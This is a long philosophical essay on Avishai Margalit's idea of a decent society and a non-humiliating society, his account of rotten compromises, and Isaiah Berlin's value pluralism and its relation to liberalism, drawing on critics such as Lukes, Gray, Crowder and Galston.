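Margalit defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. The opening chapter, published in Polish as *Upokorzenie* (Margalit, 2020), compares humiliation with fear. People have a sound reason to fear a tiger on the loose and normally none to fear a housefly, even if someone panics at the fly and stays calm near the tiger. In the same way, a person can feel humiliated without a sound reason, or have a sound reason and not feel humiliated.

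If people's feelings alone determined whether an institution was humiliating, one unusually sensitive person could make any institution in the country count as humiliating. A government could also degrade people for so long that they stopped minding, and its treatment of them would no longer count as humiliating.

Self-respect here means the honour people give themselves simply for being human, whereas self-esteem depends on what they have achieved. A student who fails a fair chemistry exam may think less of herself as a chemist, but nobody has denied that she is a person.

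Margalit held that conditions can humiliate as well as acts, but only if they result from something people did or failed to do. His example is Shakespeare's Richard III, who was so deformed that dogs barked at him. Richard had every reason to lament his fate, but no reason to feel humiliated as long as nature was responsible. A modern case would be a woman who cannot walk and has to appear in a courthouse with thirty steps and no ramp. Her paralysis may be nobody's doing, but the city chose the steps. If two bailiffs have to carry her in past the other litigants every time, she has a complaint against the city. The architect need not have meant any harm, because in Margalit's view people can humiliate others unintentionally.

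Some people regard old age or ugliness as humiliating in itself. Margalit suspected that they tacitly think of God as humiliating them. In his own account, finitude, which makes people anxious in Niebuhr's theology, cannot humiliate anyone.

### Why people depend on institutions for their self-respect

Margalit tested the idea of a decent society against the anarchist view that every governing institution humiliates people and the Stoic view that none can.

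The anarchist argues that governments force people to change their priorities, and that only individuals should be sovereign over their own lives. Margalit replied that this objection depends on showing how a stable society could exist without permanent governing institutions. If people cannot live without such institutions, their mere existence is no more humiliating than having to eat and sleep. Small communes might manage without a government, but they would be very poor by modern standards, and extreme poverty is humiliating too. An unregulated market would not help either, because monopolies and cartels can coerce people as effectively as a ministry can. Margalit also argued that democratic governments are justified partly because they protect people from humiliation by the market, including homelessness, degrading working conditions and a lack of schooling or medical care.

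The Stoic says that self-respect, unlike social honour, comes from oneself, so nobody else can take it away. Epictetus was a slave and Marcus Aurelius an emperor, yet their thoughts were equally free. Margalit's first reply comes from Nietzsche, who thought that slaves who claim indifference to their masters actually resent them. The slave's inner world includes the master, and only people who are already secure in society can ignore what others think of them.

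This reply is weaker than it looks because it concerns what most people can bear, whereas Margalit had defined humiliation by reasons, not feelings. If a slave did reach Stoic calm, Margalit should still say that the master is humiliating him. Later in the book he gave a better answer, that respecting oneself as a human being involves seeing oneself as belonging with other human beings, who can refuse to treat one as belonging.

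Margalit also considered a view he called Christian. On this view, pride is the chief sin, so a humiliating society could be good training in humility, and a truly humble person would have no reason to feel degraded. Margalit answered with the example of the soldiers who mocked Jesus and put a crown of thorns on his head. Even if Jesus had no reason to consider himself humiliated, the soldiers had good reason to consider themselves humiliators, and they were the ones guilty of arrogance. Niebuhr could easily have accepted this answer, since he worried far more about the pride of the powerful.

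Margalit's premise is that people need institutions to live and cannot fully protect their self-respect on their own from how those institutions treat them. Niebuhr found the permanent source of trouble in pride, and Shklar found it in the unequal power to coerce. Margalit finds it in dependence, which allows a clerk to injure someone who needs his signature, even without malice or the threat of force.

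No reform can end this dependence, so keeping institutions decent is a permanent task, and new institutions always bring new ways to fail. But the premise limits political ambition less than Niebuhr's does. Margalit never denied that a just society was possible, but he thought stopping humiliation was more urgent, for moral, logical and cognitive reasons. According to the summary of Margalit (2018), in *Decent Society, Memory, and Compromise*, he still put preventing injustice before promoting justice two decades later.

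### Three forms of humiliation

The most direct way to humiliate people is to treat them as if they were beasts, machines or some lower kind of human. The "as if" matters because those who do this usually know their victims are fully human. A guard who makes a prisoner bark on all fours would get no satisfaction from making a dog do it. He wants a person to acknowledge his superiority, so he needs the prisoner to be human even while he pretends otherwise.

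People can also humiliate others by excluding them from the human community, often by rejecting what Margalit called encompassing groups, such as nations and religious communities. These groups shape much of a person's life, and people belong to them without having to achieve anything. He thought that people are human in particular ways, as Catholics or Kurds for example, and that a society which rejects a legitimate encompassing group treats the group's members as if their way of being human didn't count. It may do so by giving them an inferior form of citizenship or by adopting national symbols directed against them.

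Finally, institutions humiliate people by taking away their control over their own lives. Slaves, homeless people and shopkeepers who pay protection money have all lost it in different ways. Margalit didn't regard every restriction as humiliating. A red light takes away some control, but it doesn't express one person's subordination to another.

Margalit returned to this symbolic side in *Decent equality and freedom* (1997), a reply to his critics. He argues that the humiliation in inequality and coercion depends partly on what they communicate, and singles out the idea that some people are untouchable or polluting. Two drinking fountains in the segregated American South could draw on the same pipe, so measuring how much water each person had would show no inequality, but the sign over one of them conveyed to black people that their mouths were dirty.

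Lukes objected that Margalit's examples are too varied to share one underlying wrong. They include the Nazi camps, Israeli army instructors mimicking recruits who stammer, a French school's ban on headscarves, and a newspaper that ruins a woman's privacy. Margalit described the three forms of humiliation as closely linked senses of one word, but Lukes found the links unconvincing. He argued that a person can suffer an extreme insult without losing control of anything, and that surgeons properly treat an anaesthetized patient rather like a machine.

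The surgeon example is easier to answer, since the patient agreed to the operation and the surgeon will speak to her as a person when she wakes up. As for the rest, Margalit may never have meant to give a single essence. Liszka (2020), in *Avishai Margalit*, describes him as a self-declared philosopher of examples, who trusts striking cases more than general definitions and learned much from Wittgenstein. Overlapping similarities can be enough for such a philosopher, but they are less help to a judge who has to decide a case that resembles some of the examples and not others.

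Lukes proposed a narrower idea, ascriptive humiliation, in which those with power mistreat people because of what they are (their race or sex, for instance) rather than anything they have done. It covers discrimination and the dominance of a culture whose members present their own experience as everybody's. This concept is more focused, but it leaves out people Margalit surely wanted to protect. A convicted thief whom the guards force to crawl is in prison because of something he did, and the stammering recruit may belong to the same group as his instructor.

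### Grounds for respect

If humiliation injures the respect due to human beings, somebody is bound to ask why it is due. Margalit offered three answers.

The positive answer is that all human beings share some trait that deserves respect. Achievement cannot be that trait, since people achieve very different amounts and some have achieved mainly evil. Liszka reports that Margalit chose "radical freedom", the ability to reassess one's past and change one's life for the better. On this view even a murderer deserves basic respect, because he could still become a better person. But people can also change for the worse, and it isn't obvious why only improvement should count. Someone with advanced dementia may have lost the ability altogether, yet few would conclude that a nursing home may humiliate her.

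The skeptical answer starts from the fact that people do respect one another, rather than from a trait that would justify respect. Human beings would then have value somewhat as banknotes do, because others accept them. This avoids a good deal of metaphysics, but it helps least where people most need it. In a slave society the existing practice is to respect masters and not slaves, so an abolitionist could not appeal to it. He could appeal to the practice of humanity as a whole, but that has not reliably included respect for everyone either.

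The negative answer justifies the ban on humiliation without trying to justify respect. It holds that cruelty is wrong and that humiliation is a form of cruelty, because human beings can suffer from symbols as well as from blows. This is close to Shklar's view, and it covers the woman with dementia as long as she can still be hurt. But it leaves a gap in Margalit's definition, because it explains why nobody should injure another person's self-respect without explaining when a person has a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. To explain that, he seems to need some idea of what people are entitled to expect, and therefore one of the other two answers.

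Political theory often does not need to settle why human beings matter. People who disagree about that can still agree that a guard should not make a prisoner bark like a dog. They are more likely to disagree about the headscarf, and a shared account of why human beings matter would be useful there.

### Food from a truck

Margalit used the example of a famine to show how decency differs from justice. Relief workers throw food from a truck to the hungry as if to dogs. If they do this efficiently and make sure that everyone gets a fair share, the distribution is just, but it still humiliates the people who receive the food.

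Rawls might seem open to this objection, because his principles concern who gets what. They are also meant for the members of one society, so a country could satisfy them and still humiliate foreign workers who are not members. Margalit's examples of humiliated people include illegal Mexican immigrants in the United States and Arab labourers on Israeli kibbutzim. A society that is fair to its members may also contain religious communities that humiliate their own members.

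Margalit nonetheless concluded that a just society in Rawls's sense has to be decent. Rawls included the social conditions for self-respect among the goods that a just society must distribute fairly, and throwing food at people destroys those conditions even if everyone gets an equal portion. But a decent society need not be just, since it might leave large differences in wealth untouched as long as they don't degrade anyone.

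Decency is therefore part of justice, but not necessarily a step towards it. Suppose a government could attempt a complete overhaul of taxes and property, with a one in ten chance of making the country just and a large risk of changing nothing. It could instead put the same political effort into its prisons, border posts and welfare offices, with a good chance of making them decent. Margalit thought that justice and decency can require different strategies, and that people who think only about justice may not notice that they are giving up a chance of decency.

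### A benefits office

The last part of the book discusses particular institutions. A hypothetical benefits office shows how Margalit's chapters on welfare, bureaucracy and unemployment are connected. It pays $900 a month to each of 600 people in a town, of whom 350 are too ill to work and 250 cannot find a job.

Margalit thought that poverty humiliates poor people whether or not they feel humiliated, because parents who cannot feed or house their children have lost control over something basic to a human life. Poverty closes off other choices too, and both the poor and their neighbours tend to see it as a failure of the whole person. Humiliation has to result from what people do or fail to do, but withholding the $900 is a failure to act in a country that can afford it. So the cold old woman from whom nobody wants anything has a strong claim under Margalit's account, though she had only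 a weak one under Shklar's account of fear.

Private charity could pay the same $900, but Margalit thought that a society which relied on it would still humiliate the poor, because such charity depends on pity. The giver looks down on the recipient, if only slightly, and expects gratitude, and the recipient has to keep deserving help. Welfare gives people the money as a right, so they may be glad of it but don't have to thank anyone.

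Lukes noticed that Margalit was inconsistent in condemning charity for its motive after saying that the intentions of officials don't matter. The two positions are perhaps compatible if pity humiliates only when it shows in the giver's behavior, but Margalit would then have to consider charity acceptable when donors hide their pity well.

Margalit held that a society could be decent without a concept of rights, since its members could still understand honour and humiliation. This is hard to reconcile with his case for welfare over charity, which depends on the recipient being entitled to the money. A society without a concept of rights would need some other way to free the poor from owing gratitude, perhaps a religious duty so strict that givers could take no credit for performing it.

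Welfare has often humiliated people. The English Poor Law of 1834 made workhouses harsher than the life of the poorest labourer in order to discourage applicants. Suppose the office in the town requires people to explain their illnesses at an open counter with thirty others waiting behind them, and sends inspectors to count the toothbrushes in their bathrooms. Margalit would blame these procedures rather than welfare itself, and would say that the town could change them without giving up the principle. A closed room and a letter giving reasons for each refusal would cost very little.

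A right to money does require a bureaucracy to check claims and pay them. The usual complaint is that bureaucrats treat people as numbers. But the impersonality that people resent also protects them, because a clerk who doesn't care who they are has no reason to put his cousin first. A claim number is harmless when it helps the office to find a file. It starts to humiliate when the person behind it has no other standing, so that nobody in the building will listen to anything the file leaves out. (An office in which software decides the claims makes it harder to say who is doing the humiliating.)

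Unemployment is a separate matter from poverty, since the 250 people without jobs now have an income. Margalit argued that a decent society need not guarantee anyone a paid job, but must give everyone the opportunity to find a reasonably meaningful occupation, which might be unpaid and might include study. This rules out some policies meant to help. If the office makes the 250 write forty applications a month for jobs that everyone knows do not exist, it keeps them busy but shows them that it considers their time worthless. The standard is vague, however, because people find meaning in very different things, and an official who decided for them what was meaningful would be treating them as children.

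It is hard to say how many such offices make a whole society indecent. Standpoint (2014), reviewing a book in which the British historian David Marquand took up Margalit's idea, distinguishes between using decency as an ideal by which to criticize a country and using it to judge the country as a whole. The review welcomes Marquand's concern about the humiliating effects of poverty and unemployment, but its clear examples of indecent societies are those with slavery, the Nuremberg Laws or apartheid. Margalit called his picture a utopia from which to criticize reality. "Utopia" is an odd word for an aim that was supposed to be more modest than justice, and it implies that most actual societies, including tolerable ones, will fall short of decency somewhere.

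### Who decides

Mack (1997) collected responses to the book, including Lukes's, in *The Decent Society*, a special issue of the journal *Social Research*. One contributor remarked that only someone with a very bleak view of human life could disagree with the book's governing principle. The contributors' disagreements were about how to apply it.

Lukes thought that easy cases had misled Margalit. Nobody doubts that the camps humiliated their prisoners, but people fight bitterly over symbols, especially religious ones. One family may see a crucifix on a classroom wall as a sign that they do not belong, while another sees it as part of the building. Margalit's requirement of a sound reason doesn't settle the question, because the families disagree about whether there is one. Saying that a reason is sound when someone has been excluded or treated as less than human doesn't settle it either,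 because the families would then disagree about whether that has happened.

Margalit's one rule for such disputes was that a decent society should presume that vulnerable minorities are right about which gestures humiliate them. Lukes did not trust them to be right even most of the time, since some people take offence easily out of dogmatism or for political advantage. He wanted a society with room for Jonathan Swift and Lenny Bruce, whose satire inevitably insulted somebody.

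Separating decency from civility removes part of this worry. A comedian is not an institution, so his jokes may make a society less civilized without making it less decent, and Margalit did not want the state to silence him. But he also thought that the state should not adopt or subsidize humiliating images. *The Merchant of Venice* contains a stereotype that many Jews have found degrading. A public arts council that followed the rule strictly would have to refuse money for even a very good production, which would be a real loss. But a presumption can be rebutted, so the council might hear the objections and then decide that a production that makes the audience ashamed of Shylock's tormentors does not humiliate Jews. Shklar would have proceeded in much the same way.

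Languages also differ in what their words for humiliation cover. Lagasca-Hiloma (2023), in *Decency and Dignity*, notes that *paghiyâ*, the ordinary Filipino translation of "humiliation", comes from a root that also covers shame and embarrassment. She argues that *yurak*, in the sense of desecrating someone's dignity, is closer to what Margalit meant. This need not count against Margalit, since English speakers also call losing a football match "humiliating". But it suggests that a poll asking people whether an office humiliates them would measure several things at once.

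Another essay in the special issue, Philip Pettit's "Freedom with Honor", suggests a test that is easier to apply. Pettit, a republican political philosopher, thought that to lose one's honour is to be shut out of conversation with one's fellows, either without a voice or without anyone willing to listen. An outsider could check whether a benefits office gives an applicant reasons, whether she can answer them, and whether her answer has ever changed a decision, all without having to assess her self-respect. The test would catch many humiliations but miss some, because officials can listen politely to people they are about to degrade.

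### Rotten compromises

*The Decent Society* describes what institutions must not do, but leaves open what people may agree to with a party that runs or insists on an indecent society. Margalit took up this question in lectures at Stanford in 2005, which became *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). In the printed lectures, *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, Margalit (2006) defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. The victims are usually not a party to it. The night cleaners were not a party to the wage settlement either, but their low pay did not amount to a regime of cruelty, and Margalit would probably have called that contract shabby at worst. He otherwise strongly favoured compromise, and thought peace could justify giving up a good deal of justice.

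Margalit sets the limit at cruelty and humiliation because he thinks they attack the basis of morality and not only one of its rules. Morality, in his view, concerns how human beings should treat one another simply as human beings, so a regime that systematically treats some of them as non-human rejects the assumption on which every other moral claim depends. Shklar instead appealed to what cruelty does to its victims. Margalit's argument seems less secure than hers, since slaveholders kept promises to each other and observed plenty of other moral rules for generations.

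Margalit's main test case was the American Constitution. In 1787 the northern states accepted slavery for the sake of union, allowed slave imports to continue until 1808, and agreed to hand back those who escaped. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison later called the bargain "a covenant with death and an agreement with hell." Margalit thought a society is accountable only for options that were live at the time, so nobody need blame King Hammurabi for accepting slavery in Mesopotamia, but abolition was already a live option for Thomas Jefferson.

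In the lectures, Margalit's verdict on the compromise depends on what the framers could believe in good faith. If they had good reason to think that the union would help preserve slavery, the compromise was rotten. If they thought it would end slavery sooner, it still matters how soon, and Margalit set the limit at one generation. He named the test after the Israelites who followed Moses through the desert and died before reaching the Promised Land, because he thought that nobody may sacrifice one generation for the happiness of the next. The Soviet defence of collectivization clearly fails this test. James Madison defended the 1808 clause by arguing that the old arrangement let the slave trade continue for ever. Margalit replied that twenty years already stretched the limit, given how long slaves lived. The clause also ended only the import of slaves, and slavery itself lasted until 1865.

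Margalit became stricter over time about the Constitution's compromise with slavery. In 2005 he thought that the union had probably undermined slavery more than it helped to maintain it. In a New York talk, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) said that slavery had been a cockroach in the soup rather than a fly in the ointment.

The ban itself also changed. In the talk Margalit said people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may". In the lectures he had called this phrase an overstatement and allowed one exception, for compromises that prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. Shklar made the same exception to her own rule, and it is hard to see how either could do without it. But wars are full of cruelty and humiliation, so a negotiator who wants peace badly enough can nearly always claim that the alternative is worse. Even in 2009, when asked about nuclear-armed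 regimes, Margalit conceded that a deal with an inhuman one might be acceptable under a real threat, and said he could judge such cases only one at a time.

A review in Commonweal found another ambiguity. Margalit treated Hitler's regime as worse in kind than Stalin's because Hitler denied that all human beings share a common humanity, while Stalin's regime was cruel and humiliating but did not reject that principle. This makes the wartime alliance with Stalin easier to defend, but the distinction would have meant little to a prisoner in one of Stalin's camps. And if cruel and humiliating regimes can differ this much, the definition of a rotten compromise is not enough to determine which of them one may deal with.

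Margalit considered the Munich agreement of 1938 rotten because of who signed it. If a democratic German government had asked for the same territory, he thought, its case would have been a moral one even if mistaken. Isaiah Berlin had first made him think about the subject, and Munich haunted Berlin for the rest of his life. But when Margalit complained to him about politicians who see another Munich in every negotiation, Berlin agreed, and told him about a man who was found beating a whistling kettle and explained that he couldn't stand steam locomotives and that they have to be killed while they are young.

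## Berlin's value pluralism

Berlin began with the good things people want, such as liberty, equality, mercy and knowledge, whereas Shklar and Margalit each began with an evil. He argued that no society could have all these goods in full, however rich, wise or kind its members became.

Berlin argued for value pluralism at the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He distinguished negative liberty, which people have when nobody interferes with them, from positive liberty, which is self-rule by a person or a whole people. The Spartans, for example, took part in governing themselves but had little individual liberty. Berlin regarded both kinds as ultimate values that no society could fully satisfy together, and he thought the same of many other values. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal", a prize address in Turin that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988,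 he explained how he had come to this view.

### One true answer

As a student, Berlin read Plato, the Stoics and the rationalists of the Enlightenment. He later realized they all assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together like the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. He called this view monism. Monists need not be optimists. They may think people are too stupid or too sinful to find the answers, but they believe the answers exist, even if only God knows them. Hegel and Marx thought human ideals changed as history advanced, but they still expected a harmonious ending.

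Machiavelli shook Berlin's belief in monism. Machiavelli wanted to restore something like the Roman Republic, which needed proud and bold citizens, and he observed that people who practise Christian humility and accept suffering will not build one. He did not call the Christian virtues false, and he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two ways of life. Berlin then found a similar lesson in Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century Neapolitan philosopher. Vico thought the masters of Homeric Greece were cruel and oppressive but had created the *Iliad*, which no later, more humane society could have done.

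The historian Arnaldo Momigliano, a friend of Berlin's, thought that such views amounted to relativism. Berlin disagreed. Relativism, as he understood it, treats values like tastes. If one person prefers coffee and another champagne, they have nothing more to discuss. He thought values were different because an outsider can come to see why someone would live for them. A modern reader of Homer can understand the appeal of a warrior's honour while condemning much of what the warriors did. Berlin also thought that the number of values was limited. If he met people who worshipped trees only because they were wood, he would not know what they meant.

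Berlin's distinction between values and tastes is less clear than he thought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* points out, someone who likes black coffee can easily understand a person who takes it with milk, so mutual understanding does not separate values from tastes. Understanding an aim doesn't make it acceptable either, since the pleasure of dominating others is easy to understand. Berlin therefore also relied on core moral principles that most societies have shared and that rule out slavery and ritual murder.

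Berlin called values objective, but sometimes seemed to mean only that people pursue them for their own sake, a standard almost anything could meet. His belief in a common human nature is a better basis for the claim. He admitted that only a minority of people had ever made liberty their chief ideal, but he considered it a genuine good for everyone because of that shared nature. On this view, a government that denies its people all liberty harms them even if they have never asked for any.

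Pluralists also have to decide how to regard monists, including most religious believers. Henry Hardy, Berlin's editor, holds that belief in one God and one revealed truth conflicts with pluralism. Steven Smith, a political scientist at Yale, dismisses this view in the Dublin Review of Books' *Isaiah Berlin's legacy* (2026). He regards pluralism as a second-order belief about how other beliefs can coexist, and thinks a world containing only pluralists would be barren. A person who holds that there is only one right way to live still contradicts the thesis that there are several, though Smith is surely right that pluralists should tolerate believers. Some believers avoid the contradiction by making no such claim about life on earth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Niebuhr among Berlin's contemporaries who held some version of pluralism.

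### Two constitutions

Two values can conflict and still be easy to rank. A man who misses lunch with a friend to pull a child out of a river breaks a promise, but his decision is easy. Berlin also claimed that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured against each other in a common unit. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise imagines that a slide rule could in principle make moral decisions.

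The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that makes this idea more precise. Suppose a new country is choosing between two constitutions. The first favours liberty. It caps income tax at 20 percent, lets parents found any kind of school, and forbids limits on inheritance. The second favours equality, with income tax of up to 60 percent, the same public schools for every child, and a limit of $500,000 on what anyone may inherit. Both protect free speech, elections and fair trials. After a year of study, the delegates to a convention conclude that neither is better.

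This could mean that the two constitutions are equally good. A delegate then slightly improves the liberty constitution, so that police must return seized papers within ten days instead of thirty. Everybody agrees that the new version is better than the old one. If the old version had been as good as the equality constitution, the new version would have to be better than the equality constitution too, just as adding a gram to one of two equal weights tips the scale.

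The delegates, however, do not believe that a rule about seized papers can settle whether the country should have private schools. They still think neither constitution is better. The original two were therefore not equally good, and since neither was better, they were incommensurable.

The reasoning is valid, but it assumes the delegates are right that neither constitution is better. The test alone cannot rule out a monist's reply that one is better and the delegates just can't tell. Someone who lifts two sacks of potatoes may be unable to say which is heavier, even after adding a potato to one of them, although each sack has an exact weight. For the comparison to hold, the monist has to name what corresponds to weight in constitutions, and a utilitarian would name happiness. Berlin would reply that people also want liberty and equality for their own sake, so the argument comes back to whether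 all values are really forms of one.

Incommensurable options can still differ enough for a reasonable person to choose between them. If the equality constitution also let the police hold people for a year without trial, the delegates could reject it without a common measure of the values involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a moderate view of incommensurability. On a weaker view, values have a fixed order of importance even though nobody can put numbers on them, and Berlin clearly rejected that. On a radical view, people cannot compare values at all, so reason cannot guide any choice between them. Some of Berlin's more dramatic passages suggest the radical view, but the moderate one fits his politics better, because he thought that some claims are stronger than others in a particular situation. His only explanation of how people judge this without a rule was an appeal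 to experience and a moral sense.

### Why a perfect society is impossible

Berlin thought the idea of a perfect society was "conceptually incoherent", because some great goods exclude others. Most people who doubt that such a society is possible think instead that it is out of reach.

Suppose the five members of a parole board are as kind and honest as people can be. A man who has served twenty years of a thirty-year sentence for murdering a shopkeeper is dying, and he asks to spend his last four months at home. The board knows that he is guilty, sorry and no longer dangerous. But the court promised the shopkeeper's daughter that he would serve the full thirty years, and she wants it to keep its word. Mercy is a reason to release him, and justice is a reason to refuse. Selfishness doesn't cause this conflict, and neither more money nor more information would resolve it. Whatever the board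 decides, someone will lose something they had good reason to want.

The board's difficulty lies in the values themselves, rather than in pride, unequal power or people's dependence on institutions. Berlin's reason for settling for less is that better people and better knowledge would not remove this limit. He wrote that even "wholly good and rational men" with wholly clear ideas could not reach clear-cut answers. Every political act falls short of Niebuhr's standard of love, but that standard is coherent, whereas Berlin denied that any complete ideal exists.

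Some conflicts do not start from a wrong, so they would remain even in the perfect society a monist might bring up as an objection, one with no murderers and so no parole boards. A town cannot be both a place where everybody shares a faith and knows everybody else and a place where a stranger can live unobserved among many faiths. People have good reasons to love both kinds of town. A large country could have both, but a child grows up in only one, and that town will shape what she is able to enjoy later.

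Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, suspected that such conflicts come from careless definitions. If liberty means doing whatever one likes, even a law against murder reduces it. But nobody misses the freedom to murder, so Dworkin preferred to define liberty as the freedom to do what one likes while respecting the rights of others. The law then takes away nothing of value, and a careful definition of equality might remove its conflict with liberty too. Berlin thought that people who harmonize values this way have changed the meaning of the words. Dworkin is more convincing about murder, but it is hard to see how a definition would help the parole board. Even if the board declared that true justice includes mercy, the daughter would still not have what the court had promised her.

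Berlin cared about this because he blamed belief in a final harmony, more than any other belief, for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great ideals. Someone with this belief, like the defender of collectivization described earlier, could accept that he will probably fail and still think the deaths are justified. If endless happiness counts as an unlimited gain, even a one in a thousand chance of it outweighs a million deaths, since a thousandth of an unlimited gain is also unlimited. But if the goal is contradictory, the chance is zero, and no possible gain offsets the deaths.

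This argument only works against people who want perfection. A revolutionary could promise a thousand years without hunger or war, which is not contradictory and would still seem worth enormous sacrifices. To answer him, Berlin borrowed another argument from Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical. Herzen had watched the revolutions of 1848 fail, and he thought that an infinitely distant goal was a trap, because people certainly die for it while the benefit keeps receding. Berlin allowed that coercion might be justified for a near goal if people were desperate enough. Herzen's argument is sensible, but it depends on how badly people predict the distant future and would be just as good if monism were true.

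Berlin's charge against monism is too simple as history. The French philosopher Condorcet, whom Berlin considered one of the best men who ever lived, believed that nature binds truth, happiness and virtue together. He harmed nobody for this belief, and he died in a revolutionary prison in 1794. Most slave traders, by contrast, wanted money and had no theory of a final harmony.

### The uneasy balance

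If the great goods conflict and no formula ranks them, a government has to balance them case by case, allowing "so much liberty and so much equality", so much law and so much mercy. Berlin expected the balance to need constant repair, because every solution brings new problems. Children who inherit the freedom their parents longed for forget the old troubles and face new ones that freedom has caused. Pluralists thus have a reason to fear value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it.

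In practice Berlin was a social democrat. He supported the British welfare state and, according to the Dublin Review of Books, praised Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal as a compromise between individual liberty and economic security. He thought the liberty of the strong needed limits because, as he said in Turin, total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs.

He also wanted limits that no government could cross. In 1958 he followed Benjamin Constant, the French liberal who had seen the Revolution transfer unlimited power from a king to the people's representatives without making individuals much safer. Constant concluded that the amount of power mattered more than who held it. Berlin's examples of crossing the line include declaring someone guilty without a trial, punishing people under a retroactive law, and ordering children to denounce their parents. He thought a normal person could not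 easily do such things without revulsion, even if a parliament had authorized them. But he wrote little about the courts and other institutions that would enforce these limits, and critics have faulted him for it. Shklar offers pluralists more guidance on how to restrain the police.

The balance can also shift in an emergency. Steven Smith cites Abraham Lincoln, who suspended habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) during the American Civil War, and concludes that pluralism must sometimes yield to the needs of national unity. But a pluralist can accept Lincoln's decision without compromising pluralism, since security is one of the values to be balanced. However, a less scrupulous president could make the same argument, and Berlin offers no standard for showing that he is wrong.

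### The first public duty

In Turin, Berlin said that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering. He said a government should keep a balance that prevents desperate situations and intolerable choices, and he called this the first requirement for a decent society. Margalit published his book on the subject eight years later.

The duty to avoid suffering does not follow from pluralism alone. The claim that there are many genuine goods, none of which always outranks the rest, gives no reason to put avoiding suffering before liberty or knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the missing premise in Berlin's humanism, his belief that human beings matter most and that the first moral priority is to avoid harming them. This premise supports his conclusion, but someone who already accepts it hardly needs pluralism to reach it.

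Pluralism does rule out one excuse for cruelty, since nobody who accepts it can defend a labour camp as necessary for a final harmony. But a pluralist could still defend great cruelty for the sake of a limited good, fully aware of the sacrifice. Machiavelli, as Berlin read him, knew that Roman glory was incompatible with Christian goodness and preferred the glory. An admirer of Homer might think the *Iliad* worth the suffering of the people the Greek masters oppressed. A humanist would find both positions monstrous, but a person can hold either without believing that all values fit together.

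A better argument would be that extreme suffering prevents people from pursuing almost anything else. A woman who is starving or under torture cannot do much with her liberty, her friendships or her love of music. Whichever of these goods someone ranks highest, they have a reason to oppose such suffering. The argument assumes that her life counts as much as the lives of people who might benefit from her suffering, so it still relies on a modest form of humanism, though it needs no scale for weighing suffering against music. Most people would accept that assumption, and they agree more readily on the great evils than on the best way to live.

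Berlin was less consistent about how firm the duty is. In the Turin address he said that priorities are "never final and absolute", and he listed torturing children for information about dangerous criminals among the agonizing choices of recent times. Later in the same address he named torture, even for a political good, among the things on which no compromise is justified. If he meant this, a pluralist should reject torturing the children whatever the circumstances.

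### Whether pluralists have to be liberals

Berlin believed that pluralism and liberalism belong together. When values conflict, people have to choose between them, and the choices shape what they do and who they become, so they will want to make these choices themselves. When genuine values conflict, there may also be no single right choice that a ruler could impose to stop people from choosing wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Berlin also regarded choosing for oneself as central to being a moral agent, a view that does not strictly follow from pluralism.

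In an imaginary remote valley of three thousand people, the elders choose everyone's trade and spouse. Nobody is hungry or lonely, old crafts and songs survive, and most people are content. The schools teach nothing about other ways of living.

The British philosopher John Gray, in *Isaiah Berlin* (1995), accepted pluralism and concluded that liberalism has no claim to be right for every society. Liberty is one genuine good among several, and the valley has given up much of it for security and belonging. If these goods have no general ranking, a pluralist cannot say that the valley has made a mistake. The lack of a single right answer also does not show that each person should choose for himself, since the elders could choose for everyone. Gray has found a real gap in Berlin's argument, which Gray's critics have tried to fill in different ways.

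The Australian political theorist George Crowder once took a position close to John Gray's. In 1994 he argued that pluralism gives liberalism no support, and Berlin and Bernard Williams wrote a joint reply. Crowder later changed his mind, and in *The Problem of Value Pluralism* (2019) he derives three norms from pluralism: diversity of values, personal autonomy and inclusive democracy. If many goods are genuine, a society has a reason to make room for many of them. People who must choose among them without a formula also need to be able to think for themselves.

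Gray could reply that a world with some such valleys contains more ways of life than a world of liberal cities, so the argument from diversity does not clearly support Crowder. Autonomy is the stronger argument, but it matters most to people who know they have alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crowder now thinks that pluralism justifies liberalism only under modern conditions. This seems a reasonable concession, because once the valley has telephones, its elders can keep the young ignorant of other lives only by censorship or force. In *Isaiah Berlin in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), Crowder still defends liberal pluralism, but as a revision and extension of Berlin's view.

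William Galston, an American political theorist, puts less weight on autonomy. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he argued for a strong presumption that individuals and groups should be free to live by their own sense of what gives life value. He would mostly leave the valley alone as long as people could leave, whereas Crowder would have more reason to change its schools. But a girl who has never heard of another way of life is hardly free to leave, so Galston's condition may require some of the same changes. In *Moral Pluralism and Liberal Democracy* (2009), he also credits Berlin with the view that people can identify the greatest evils even though they cannot establish one greatest good. If the elders beat people who tried to leave, Galston could therefore condemn them without ranking liberty above belonging.

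Jonathan Riley, another political theorist, interprets the moral minimum that Berlin thought nearly all societies share as a set of basic rights. These rights take priority over other values, so the conflicts Berlin described arise mainly once the rights are secure. That priority would protect the valley's dissenters too. But Riley has to explain why rights are exempt from the conflicts that affect all other values. Gray thought they were not exempt, and the right to privacy does often conflict with the right to free speech.

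Myers (2010), in *From Pluralism to Liberalism*, rejects attempts to make Berlin's pluralism a moral foundation for liberalism. She thinks many of his defenders misread him when they describe it as limited rather than radical for this purpose. Berlin's own words give her some support. He ended the 1958 lecture by conceding that the ideal of free choice might be only the "late fruit of our declining capitalist civilization", but he thought it no less worth defending and called the wish for an eternal guarantee a sign of immaturity. On this reading, a liberal cannot prove to the elders of a traditional valley community that they are wrong, but they can discuss what its daughters are missing and how lonely his city is.

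## Why put the worst first, and how strict the priority can be

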